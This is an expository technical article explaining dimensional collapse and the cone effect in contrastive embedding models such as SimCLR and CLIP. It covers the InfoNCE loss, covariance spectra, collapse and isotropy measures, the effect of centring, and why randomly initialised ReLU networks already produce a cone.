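# Dimensional collapse and the cone effect in contrastive pre-training

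## Embeddings, contrastive losses and the unit sphere

Contrastive pre-training uses pairs of inputs that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption, to train a neural network to produce similar outputs for paired inputs and different outputs for unrelated ones. The data doesn't need to be labelled by hand. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim et al., 2023) traces the idea to a loss function from 1993 and dates the revival of label-free training in general to 2020, when very large datasets and high-memory processors had become available.

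Networks trained with a contrastive loss often produce outputs that vary along far fewer directions than the space allows (dimensional collapse) and tend to point in roughly the same direction (the cone effect). Researchers disagree about whether dimensional collapse causes the cone effect. Defining the two effects exactly requires some vector geometry.

### Encoders, embeddings and cosines

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, into a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's embedding. An embedding of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Embeddings are useful because of their positions relative to one another. For instance, an image search can return the images whose embeddings are most similar to that of the query.

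The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Doubling u doubles both the dot product and ‖u‖, so the cosine stays the same.

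Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the embeddings, so most contrastive methods divide each embedding by its length. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every embedding then lies on the unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. On the sphere, the cosine of two points u and v is their dot product, and their squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so pushing two embeddings apart is the same as lowering their cosine.

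### InfoNCE

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network has done on a batch of examples, and training lowers it in small steps. The standard contrastive loss got its name, InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who trained networks to pick out the true continuation of a signal from among random samples. The task is multiple choice. There is one input, the anchor, and there are N candidates, of which one, the positive, belongs with the anchor. The other N − 1 are negatives. In the form that later image models use, the loss for anchor i is

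ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between anchor i and candidate j, and sᵢᵢ is the anchor's similarity to its own positive. The temperature τ > 0 divides every similarity. The sum runs over all the candidates, including the positive, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the probability that the network assigns to the positive. Turning scores into probabilities this way is called softmax. The negative logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The loss for a batch is the average over its anchors.

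Take a batch of three images with their captions, invented similarities, and a temperature of 0.1:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 | Probability of own caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Image 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Image 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.35 |

For image 1, dividing by the temperature gives 5, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 175.9, so the first softmax probability is 148.4/175.9, or 0.84. Image 3 is more similar to caption 2 than to its own caption, and its loss of 1.35 is higher than the 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) that would result from giving all three captions equal probability. The average loss over the batch is 0.64. Adding 0.4 to all nine similarities would not change any of the losses, because it would multiply the numerator and denominator of each softmax by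 the same factor.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) derives the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of a training step. The step moves the anchor towards its positive with weight (1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability assigned to the positive, and away from each negative with weight equal to that negative's probability divided by τ. Image 3 moves towards caption 3 with weight 7.4, away from caption 2 with weight 7.1, and away from caption 1 with weight 0.35. Nearly all of the repulsion comes from caption 2, the negative that is easiest to confuse with the positive.

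Temperature controls how much the losses differ between images. At τ = 1, the losses for images 1 and 3 are 0.94 and 1.07, both close to the loss for guessing, even though image 1 is matched correctly and image 3 is not. At τ = 0.01, the loss for image 1 is close to zero and the loss for image 3 is 10.

### One encoder or two

Chen and colleagues' SimCLR needs only images. It makes two views of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and passes both through the same encoder. The two views of an image are positives for each other, and the other 2(N − 1) views in a batch of N images are negatives. At the default batch size of 4,096, each view has 8,190 negatives. Chen and colleagues call the loss NT-Xent. It is InfoNCE with cosine similarity and a temperature, and *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) writes it that way.

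SimCLR places a projector, a small extra network, between its encoder and its loss. The encoder outputs 2,048 numbers, called the representation. The projector reduces these to 128 numbers, called the embedding, and the loss is computed on the embedding. After training, Chen and colleagues discarded the projector and kept the representation, because a simple classifier did more than 10% better on it than on the projector's output. They conjectured that the loss trains the projector to discard whatever differs between two views of an image, even if it is useful. To test this, they trained networks with rotated images as well. A classifier could tell which of four rotations an image had undergone 67.6% of the time from the representation, but only 25.6% of the time from the projector's output, barely better than chance.

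In the same experiments, normalisation and temperature both affected accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With unit-length embeddings, accuracy was 64.4% at a temperature of 0.1 and 58.0% at a temperature of 1. Without normalisation it was about 57%, even though the network solved the matching task more often (92% of the time, against 88% for the best normalised version). A network can evidently improve at the matching task while its features become less useful.

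*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model with two encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. Each encoder ends in a linear projector, a single matrix that maps its output into a shared space. This space has 512 dimensions in the two smaller versions that use a vision transformer as the image encoder. Unlike SimCLR's projector, CLIP's projectors are kept after training because an image and a caption could not be compared without them.

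A CLIP batch gives a table like the one above, but with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns. The loss is the average of InfoNCE along the rows, which matches each image to a caption, and InfoNCE down the columns, which matches each caption to an image. In the small example the column loss is 0.60, so the averaged loss is 0.62. Training also adjusts the temperature, which starts at 0.07. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its final value as 0.01, the lowest that the cap set by Radford and colleagues allows.

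Each entry in that table compares an image (row) with a caption (column), so an image's negatives are always captions and a caption's negatives are always images. *IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami et al., 2026) derives the same point from the gradient, where the only image-to-image term pairs an image with itself and only keeps the embedding's length fixed. CLIP therefore pushes two images apart only through captions, whereas SimCLR does so directly.

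Some models combine the two schemes. SLIP adds a SimCLR-style loss on pairs of image views to CLIP's loss, and *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports that this makes comparisons between images more reliable. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) has since reopened the question of how much the lack of such a loss degrades CLIP's image-to-image similarities.

### Mean, covariance and singular values

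To find out how many dimensions a set of embeddings uses, one first computes the mean vector z̄, the average of all the embeddings, and subtracts it from each of them. This step is centring. The covariance matrix, in the form that Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, use, is then

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

where N now counts the embeddings. For embeddings with d coordinates, C is a d × d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.

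Four points in the plane are enough to show what it captures: (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 4), left unnormalised to keep the numbers simple. Their mean is (3, 3), and after centring they are (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both coordinates have a variance of 2.5, and the off-diagonal entry is 2:

C = [ 2.5  2 ; 2  2.5 ]

The points lie close to a slanting line. The diagonal of the covariance matrix doesn't show this, because the variance is the same in both dimensions, but the singular values do. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines the singular value decomposition as a factorization of a matrix into U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect the space and Σ stretches it along perpendicular axes by amounts called the singular values. For a covariance matrix, the singular values are the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction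 of greatest variance. In the example they are 4.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), so 90% of the variance lies in one direction.

If the points are instead (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 5), the singular values of their covariance matrix are 5 and 0. The four points still differ, but only along a line, so the second dimension is unused. The singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, are the spectrum of the embeddings, and zeros or near-zeros at the end indicate unused dimensions.

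Centring also removes information about where the cloud of embeddings sits. Adding (10, 0) to all four points moves the mean but leaves C unchanged, so the spectrum describes only how embeddings differ from each other. Cosines can change a great deal when the cloud shifts because they depend on angles at the origin.

### Random directions in 512 dimensions

Intuition from two or three dimensions is a poor guide to what counts as a high cosine, because random vectors in high dimensions are, as *Mathematics of Data Science* puts it, "almost always almost orthogonal". For example, to find the cosine between a fixed unit vector in 512 dimensions and another chosen at random from the sphere, we can rotate the space so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis. Rotation preserves angles, so the cosine is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of that vector's 512 coordinates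 add up to 1, so by symmetry each square is 1/512 on average. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√512, or 0.044, in size, which puts the angle within about two and a half degrees of a right angle. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosines average out to zero over many pairs.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact probability density of the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In the plane the exponent is zero and all angles are equally likely, so the chance of a cosine of 0.5 or more, meaning an angle of at most 60 degrees, is one in three. In 512 dimensions the exponent is 510. The sine of 60 degrees is 0.866, so the density at 60 degrees is 0.866^510, or about 10⁻³², times the density at 90 degrees. The chance that two random directions have a cosine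 of 0.5 or more is less than one in 10³³.

Liang and colleagues used CLIP's trained encoders to compute the cosine between every pair of images and every pair of captions in a set of 5,000 captioned photographs. The average was 0.47 for one encoder and 0.51 for the other, more than ten times the typical cosine between random vectors. Some resemblance among everyday photographs is to be expected, but most of the roughly 12 million pairs in each average have no particular connection.

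Jing and colleagues trained a SimCLR model on ImageNet, computed the spectrum of its 128-dimensional embeddings, and found that a number of the singular values had dropped to zero. They describe this result as "contrary to intuition", since one would expect repulsion between negatives to spread the embeddings over every available dimension. So a loss that pushes embeddings apart can still produce embeddings that span only some of their dimensions, or that point in similar directions.

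## What dimensional collapse and the cone effect are, and how each is measured

A set of embeddings shows dimensional collapse when the embeddings differ from one another, but along far fewer directions than the space has dimensions. It shows the cone effect when the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs is well above zero, meaning that the embeddings share a common direction. Both definitions apply regardless of how the network came to produce the embeddings.

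### Where the terms come from

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "dimensional collapse" in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, a study of networks that learn without negatives. The loss for these networks only pulls together the two views of each image, so a network can bring it to zero by giving every image the same embedding. They trained a network with two output numbers on small photographs and plotted the outputs, which all landed on one point. When they added a layer that rescales each coordinate to a variance of 1, which rules out a single point, the outputs lay along a line because one coordinate had become nearly a copy of the other. The outputs filled the plane only when the layer also removed correlations. With 128 outputs, rescaling alone gave every coordinate a standard deviation of 1, but the correlations between coordinates averaged 0.99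 in absolute value.

Jing and colleagues applied the term to contrastive training and defined it by the space that the embeddings span. Balestriero and colleagues describe it as redundancy between coordinates, which is close to how Hua and colleagues detected it. These descriptions can disagree. Suppose that embeddings vary in only ten directions. If those directions are coordinate axes, the remaining coordinates are constant and there may be no correlation between any coordinates. If the directions are slanted relative to the axes, every coordinate varies and many of them correlate. The spectrum is the same in both cases, so it is safer to examine the spectrum.

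The name "cone effect" comes from Liang and colleagues, who based it on the lowest cosine as well as the average. They measured CLIP's two encoders and also a ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, whose embeddings had an average cosine of 0.56. The lowest cosine between any two embeddings was 0.23 for the ResNet, 0.05 for CLIP's images and 0.01 for its captions. Any two of the 5,000 embeddings from the same encoder were therefore less than 90 degrees apart.

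Language researchers had seen the same thing earlier and called it anisotropy. The word now has two meanings. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) uses it for a narrow cone in which even unrelated inputs have high cosine similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) uses it to mean that a few dominant directions hold most of the variance, which is much closer to dimensional collapse. Two papers can therefore report the same measurements for a model and still differ on whether it is anisotropic.

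Dimensional collapse and the cone effect are distinct from three related phenomena. In complete collapse, every input receives the same embedding. Neural collapse occurs late in the training of classifiers on labelled data, when the embeddings of each class shrink towards their class average and the class averages spread out symmetrically. The modality gap is the separation between a model's image and text embeddings, which Liang and colleagues measure as the difference between the two mean vectors.

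### The identity that separates them

For embeddings of unit length, one short calculation shows how the two effects differ. The squared length of the mean vector z̄ is its dot product with itself:

‖z̄‖² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ · zⱼ

On the unit sphere each dot product is a cosine, so the right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs. The average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean is

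(1/N) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖² = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖² − ‖z̄‖² = 1 − ‖z̄‖²

This is the total variance, and it equals the sum of the singular values in the spectrum. Hence:

average cosine = ‖z̄‖²  and  total variance = 1 − ‖z̄‖²

CLIP's image embeddings have an average cosine of 0.47, so their mean vector has length √0.47, or about 0.69, and their total variance is 0.53. The cone effect thus concerns how much variance there is, while dimensional collapse concerns how that variance is distributed across directions, which the identity does not determine.

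The double sum includes each embedding paired with itself, which has a cosine of 1. Leaving those pairs out gives a mean cosine of (N‖z̄‖² − 1)/(N − 1). The difference is negligible with thousands of embeddings but can matter with 50. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes this correction and derives the same identity for a diversity measure from ecology.

For vectors of any length, the average squared length equals the squared length of the mean plus the total variance. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, applied this rule to the vectors that language models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute for the same word in different sentences. In the middle layers, the average squared length varied little from word to word, so words with a longer mean vector had less variance. On the unit sphere, the average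 squared length is always 1, so the squared length of the mean and the total variance sum to 1.

### Four cases in 512 dimensions

The identity fixes only the amount of variance, so either effect can occur without the other. Four artificial sets of unit vectors cover the combinations.

The full sphere consists of vectors drawn uniformly from all directions. By symmetry, their mean is zero and each of the 512 dimensions accounts for 1/512 of the variance.

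The collapsed sphere consists of unit vectors drawn uniformly from a 10-dimensional subspace. Opposite vectors are equally likely, so the mean vector and the average cosine are again zero, even though 502 of the 512 dimensions are unused.

In the full cone, every embedding has the form 0.75m + 0.661u, where m is a fixed unit vector and u is a random unit vector perpendicular to m. The squares of the two coefficients, 0.5625 and 0.4375, add up to 1, so every embedding has unit length. The mean embedding has length 0.75, the average cosine between embeddings is 0.5625, and the variance is spread equally over the 511 directions perpendicular to m.

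The collapsed cone has the same mean, but u comes from only 10 of the 511 directions.

| | Average cosine | Total variance | Nonzero singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sphere | 0 | 1 | 512, each 0.00195 |
| Collapsed sphere | 0 | 1 | 10, each 0.1 |
| Full cone | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 511, each 0.00086 |
| Collapsed cone | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 10, each 0.04375 |

Every embedding in the full cone has the same value, 0.75, along m. A direction along which the embeddings do not vary is a constant direction. The full cone has only one, and its embeddings still vary along the other 511 directions, so it hardly counts as collapsed. The collapsed sphere and the collapsed cone each have 502 constant directions. In the collapsed sphere, the embeddings' value is zero along all of them, whereas in the collapsed cone it is 0.75 along one and zero along the other 501. Collapse alone therefore does not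 determine the average cosine, which depends on the embeddings' values along the constant directions and on their mean along the others.

Real data can come close to the full cone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* asked 15 language models for metaphors on twelve topics, 50 times per model and topic, and embedded the answers with an OpenAI model. Answers about time were the most alike, with an average cosine of 0.854 within a model, because about 80% of them compared time to a river. But after centring, the same answers had the second-highest effective rank of the twelve topics, because their small differences from the standard river answer were spread over many directions.

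### Measures of the cone

*The Shape of Learning* (2023) writes the average cosine as

average cosine = 2/(N(N − 1)) Σ_{i<j} cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The sum has about N²/2 terms, so researchers often sample it. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) used 100,000 pairs, and *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) used 1,000 per layer. The identity makes sampling unnecessary, because one can instead normalise the embeddings, average them and square the length of the result.

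The minimum cosine is the lowest cosine over all pairs of embeddings. It can show that the embeddings do not form a cone when the average cosine suggests that they do. For example, if four fifths of the embeddings point one way and the rest point the opposite way, the mean has length 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the average cosine is 0.36, but the minimum is −1. However, the minimum depends on a single pair and can fall but not rise as the sample grows, so minima from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

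The minimum cosine also gives some indication of the spectrum. If CLIP's image embeddings spread evenly around their mean, as the full cone does, their cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the lowest among 12 million pairs would be around 0.35. Liang and colleagues found a minimum of 0.05, so the spread must be quite uneven.

Diera and colleagues use a mean-norm ratio alongside the average cosine:

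mean-norm ratio = ‖(1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ‖ / ((1/N) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖)

For unit vectors the denominator is 1 and the ratio is ‖z̄‖, the square root of the average cosine, so a ratio of 0.75 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.5625. Diera and colleagues did not normalise their vectors, but the relation still nearly holds. In CodeLlama, one of the models they studied, the lowest average cosine in any layer was 0.74, which has a square root of 0.86, and the lowest ratio was 0.85.

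Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) makes this point by comparing models with random vectors. In 16 dimensions, one random pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.41, while in 512 dimensions one in twenty has a cosine above 0.07. The number of dimensions matters more when judging a single pair than when judging an average, because random cosines cancel out in the average.

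A few coordinates can also produce a high average cosine on their own. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits the cosine into one term per coordinate and finds that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate it in language models. For unit vectors, a coordinate's contribution to the average cosine is the square of the mean vector's value there. A mean vector with 0.75 in one coordinate and zero elsewhere gives an average cosine of about 0.56, as does one with 0.033 in all 512 coordinates. Plotting the mean vector distinguishes the two cases.

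The order of centring and normalising also matters. The identity holds for the normalised vectors, so centring before normalising does not guarantee an average cosine of zero. For example, nine points at −1 on a line and one at 9 have a mean of zero. Because cosine does not depend on length, 36 of the 45 pairs have a cosine of 1 and nine have a cosine of −1, for an average of 0.6.

Rudman and colleagues reject the average cosine altogether. They call a set isotropic if its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all directions have equal variance, wherever the mean lies. From this definition they derived six properties that a measure of isotropy should have. The average cosine had only one of them, invariance to rotation. It is near zero for any zero-mean Gaussian cloud, even one with 75 times as much variance in one direction as in the other. Their objection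 is right if the aim is to detect collapse, but it doesn't apply to measuring the cone, because a measure of the cone should depend on the mean.

### Measures of collapse

Measures of collapse reduce the spectrum λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d to a single number. Most start with each direction's share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ.

Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, define the effective dimension as the smallest number of leading directions that together hold a fraction γ of the variance:

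effective dimension = the smallest k with p₁ + … + p_k ≥ γ

They set γ to 0.99 and say that dimensional collapse occurs when the effective dimension is much smaller than d, but they don't specify how much smaller.

Effective rank uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are distributed:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If k directions share the variance equally, each pᵢ is 1/k, the entropy is log k, and the effective rank is k. If the shares are unequal, the effective rank is less than the number of directions with nonzero variance and may not be a whole number. Dinh and Vo (2026) apply this formula to the covariance matrix in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*.

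RankMe, from Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, is a variant that they designed to predict a network's accuracy without labels. It uses the same exponential of the entropy, but the shares come from the singular values of the N × d matrix of embeddings itself:

p_k = σ_k / Σⱼ σⱼ + ε

where ε is a tiny constant for numerical stability. There are two differences from the covariance version. Garrido and colleagues do not centre the embeddings, and the σ_k correspond to square roots of variances, which gives weak directions more weight. A direction with a hundredth of another's variance counts for a tenth as much. They compute RankMe from 25,600 embeddings and recommend comparing it only between runs of the same training method.

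The participation ratio replaces the entropy with a sum of squares:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

It also equals k when k directions share the variance equally. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls it a soft count of the nonzero values, since a new direction with very little variance barely changes it but raises the exact rank by one. The paper also repeats an earlier finding that the directions it counts typically hold 70–80% of the variance.

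IsoScore, the measure that Rudman and colleagues propose, lies between 0 and 1. To compute it, one rotates the data onto the directions of the spectrum and lists the n variances. The next step scales this list to length √n and finds its distance from a list of ones, which is what perfectly equal variances would give. Dividing that distance by its largest possible value, √(2(n − √n)), gives the isotropy defect δ. Then

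IsoScore = [(n − δ²(n − √n))² − n] / (n(n − 1))

This looks unlike the other measures, but the square roots cancel. The squared distance is 2n − 2√(n · PR), where PR is the participation ratio. Substituting it leaves

IsoScore = (PR − 1)/(n − 1)

so IsoScore is the participation ratio, rescaled.

IsoScore's rescaling of the participation ratio can make real changes look small. Meyer and Buys trained nine language models further on African languages with a penalty on the average cosine. In the last layer, the average cosine fell by between 0.18 and 0.69, while IsoScore changed by at most 0.011. This is good evidence that the two quantities can change separately. But the largest Llama model they used has vectors with 4,096 coordinates, so its IsoScore change of 0.003 corresponds to a drop of about 12 in the participation ratio.

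All these measures agree when the nonzero variances are equal, but they can differ widely when the variances are uneven. The four points near a slanting line in the previous section had singular values of 4.5 and 0.5. Their effective dimension at 99% is 2, their effective rank is 1.38 and their participation ratio is 1.22. Taking square roots first, as RankMe does, gives 1.75. A long tail makes the disagreement much larger. If one direction holds 90% of the variance and a hundred others hold 0.1% each, the effective dimension is 91, the effective rank is 2.2 and the participation ratio is 1.2. Whether such a set has collapsed depends on whether the tail contains information or noise, which cannot be determined from the spectrum. *The Shape of Learning* and Parupudi report only the share of the variance in the most dominant direction. That share is 0.9 here, and it would still be 0.9 if a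 single other direction held all the remaining variance.

Small samples bias the results towards collapse. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio. When every coordinate is available and only the inputs are a sample, it becomes

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/N + 1/(true ratio)

For the full sphere, whose true ratio is 512, a sample of 500 embeddings gives about 253 and a sample of 5,000 gives about 464. For the collapsed sphere, whose true ratio is 10, even 500 embeddings give 9.8. So a small sample can make a well-spread set look half collapsed, but it barely changes the estimate for a set that has collapsed. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator. IsoScore has the same bias, and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) introduces IsoScore*, which adjusts the covariance estimate to make the score more stable on small samples.

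Dividing by the total also removes information about the amount of variance. Suppose a network is close to complete collapse, with an average cosine of 0.9999, and its remaining variance is evenly distributed. Its effective rank is then 511, the same as for the full cone. At exact complete collapse, the total is zero and the shares are undefined. An effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without the total variance or, equivalently, the average cosine. Dinh and Vo track both effective rank and average cosine in their study of networks that predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a text, but they read a fall in the first and a rise in the second as signs of the same collapse. In the full cone, the average cosine rises without a fall in effective rank.

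The standard measure of uniformity responds much more strongly to a cone than to a loss of dimensions. It is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) over pairs, and lower values mean a more even spread over the sphere. In experiments with random vectors, *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) set a growing fraction of the coordinates to zero and found that the measure stayed almost the same even at 80%. Random vectors are nearly at right angles in 102 dimensions, just as they are in 512, so the distances between them barely change. The measure is about −3.98 for the full sphere and −3.92 with 102 dimensions, but it rises to −3.25 for the collapsed sphere and −1.75 for the full cone.

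### What happens without centring

Every collapse formula except RankMe's assumes that the mean vector has already been subtracted. Skipping this step replaces the covariance matrix C with C + z̄z̄ᵀ, which adds a direction of strength ‖z̄‖² to the spectrum. Because ‖z̄‖² is the average cosine, the cone effect then shows up in the results as collapse.

In the full cone, the uncentred spectrum has one value of 0.5625 and 511 values of 0.00086. The entropy is

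−0.5625 log 0.5625 − 0.4375 log 0.00086 = 0.32 + 3.09 = 3.41

and exp(3.41) is about 30. With centring, the effective rank is 511. The embeddings are the same, and they still vary in 511 directions.

| | Full sphere | Collapsed sphere | Full cone | Collapsed cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension at 99%, centred | 507 | 10 | 506 | 10 |
| Effective dimension at 99%, uncentred | 507 | 10 | 501 | 11 |
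| Effective rank, centred | 512 | 10 | 511 | 10 |
| Effective rank, uncentred | 512 | 10 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Participation ratio, centred | 512 | 10 | 511 | 10 |
| Participation ratio, uncentred | 512 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| RankMe (uncentred by design) | 512 | 10 | 460 | 9.7 |
| IsoScore (centred by design) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Skipping centring distorts the participation ratio most. Without centring, the ratio is 3.2 for the full cone, which varies in 511 directions, and 3.0 for the collapsed cone, which varies in only 10. For unit vectors, the uncentred participation ratio equals 1 divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/(average cosine)². CLIP's image embeddings have an average cosine of 0.47, which limits their uncentred ratio to 4.5 however many directions they vary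 in.

The effective dimension at 99% hardly changes in these examples, because a single extra direction adds at most one to the count and the threshold is high enough to include nearly all the others. In very narrow cones, however, once the average cosine reaches 0.99, the mean direction alone passes the threshold and the uncentred effective dimension is 1. RankMe falls only from 511 to 460 for the full cone, because the square roots reduce the weight of the mean relative to the many weak directions.

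Subtracting the joint mean from a pool of equal numbers of image and text embeddings leaves the image mean and the text mean on opposite sides of the origin. If these two means are a distance g apart, they add g²/4 to the variance along the line between them. The modality gap then appears in the spectrum as a strong direction, even if neither kind of embedding varies along it. Computing the mean and spectrum separately for images and text avoids this.

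### How wide is the cone?

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much of the sphere a cone with an average cosine of 0.56 takes up. That cosine corresponds to an angle of 55.9 degrees, which they treated as the cone's full opening, from one side to the other. On a circle, this is 15.5% of the circumference. For a sphere in three dimensions, they report 3.34% of the surface, although their formula gives 5.8%. For 512 dimensions, they put the share below 1 in 2⁵¹².

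The cone's width depends on the angle between an embedding and the cone's axis, whereas 56 degrees is the angle between two embeddings. The axis is the direction of the mean vector, which by the identity has length √0.56, or 0.748. The average cosine between the embeddings and the axis equals that length, so a typical embedding lies about 42 degrees from the axis and the cone's full opening is about 83 degrees.

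In 512 dimensions, embeddings on an 83-degree cone are only 56 degrees apart on average, because there are so many directions in which to lean away from the axis that two embeddings almost never lean in opposite ones. If they spread evenly, as in the full cone, their components perpendicular to the axis are nearly perpendicular to each other and add almost nothing to the dot product. The dot product is therefore about 0.748 × 0.748 = 0.56, the product of their cosines with the axis.

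With the corrected angle, the cone takes up 23% of the circle, 12.6% of the ordinary sphere and about 1 part in 2³⁰⁸ of the sphere in 512 dimensions. The last figure is far larger than the original estimate, but the conclusion that the cone fills a tiny part of the sphere still holds.

Surface area is a poor guide to narrowness in high dimensions, however. In 512 dimensions, a cone that reaches 80 degrees from its axis covers only about 0.004% of the sphere, even though its angle is close to a hemisphere's and embeddings near its edge would have an average cosine of only 0.03. The full cone is also empty inside, because every embedding lies 41 degrees from the axis. The angle from the axis is easier to interpret than surface area. An embedding from the ResNet typically lies about 42 degrees from the shared axis, whereas a random vector would lie within a few degrees of 90.

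## Why untrained networks already produce a cone

An untrained network has random weights that neither data nor a loss has shaped. Liang and colleagues ran their 5,000 captioned photographs through untrained versions of the three encoders they had measured earlier, and in all three the average cosine was higher than after training. In the untrained ResNet, no two photographs had embeddings more than 19 degrees apart. The researchers then replaced the photographs with random static and the captions with random sequences of tokens, the word pieces a language model takes as input.

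| Average cosine | Trained, real inputs | Untrained, real inputs | Untrained, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| CLIP image encoder | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Word frequencies cannot be a necessary cause of the cone if it appears with no training and no real words. Language researchers had attributed the cone to word frequencies because a few very common words can bias training, and this bias may still matter in trained language models.

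### The positive mean of a ReLU layer

A basic network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each coordinate of the result. Image networks mostly use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With random weights, each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative before the ReLU. Afterwards no coordinate is negative, so the outputs share a positive mean and any two are at most 90 degrees apart.

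The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the weights are Gaussian with mean zero, scaled so that each coordinate has a variance of 1 before the ReLU. After the ReLU, a coordinate has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.40, and a mean square of 1/2. If two inputs are perpendicular, their coordinates before the ReLU are independent, so the average product of their outputs is 0.40², or 1/(2π). Dividing by the mean square gives the cosine:

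cosine = (1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.318

One layer reduces the angle between the two vectors from 90 degrees to 71. This reduction does not depend on the layer's width, so adding dimensions does not prevent it. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found the same effect in random vectors with all-positive coordinates, whose average cosine settled at a clearly positive value as the dimension grew.

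Any activation function whose outputs have a positive mean has this effect. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that can output slightly negative values, gives 0.19 by the same calculation. The sigmoid, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, gives 0.85.

### The cosine map

For two inputs with any cosine ρ, a wide random ReLU layer without biases produces outputs with cosine

ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ] / π

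*A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (Nachum, Hazła and colleagues, 2021) traces this formula to Cho and Saul (2009) and two later papers. The lengths of the inputs do not matter, because doubling an input doubles the output without changing its direction. The layer must be wide because the formula describes an average over neurons, and a narrow layer can deviate from that average.

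Setting ρ = 0 gives 1/π again. Feeding each result back into the formula gives the cosine after every further layer:

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 | 0.681 | 0.872 | 0.996 |
| Angle | 90° | 71° | 60° | 53° | 47° | 29° | 5° |

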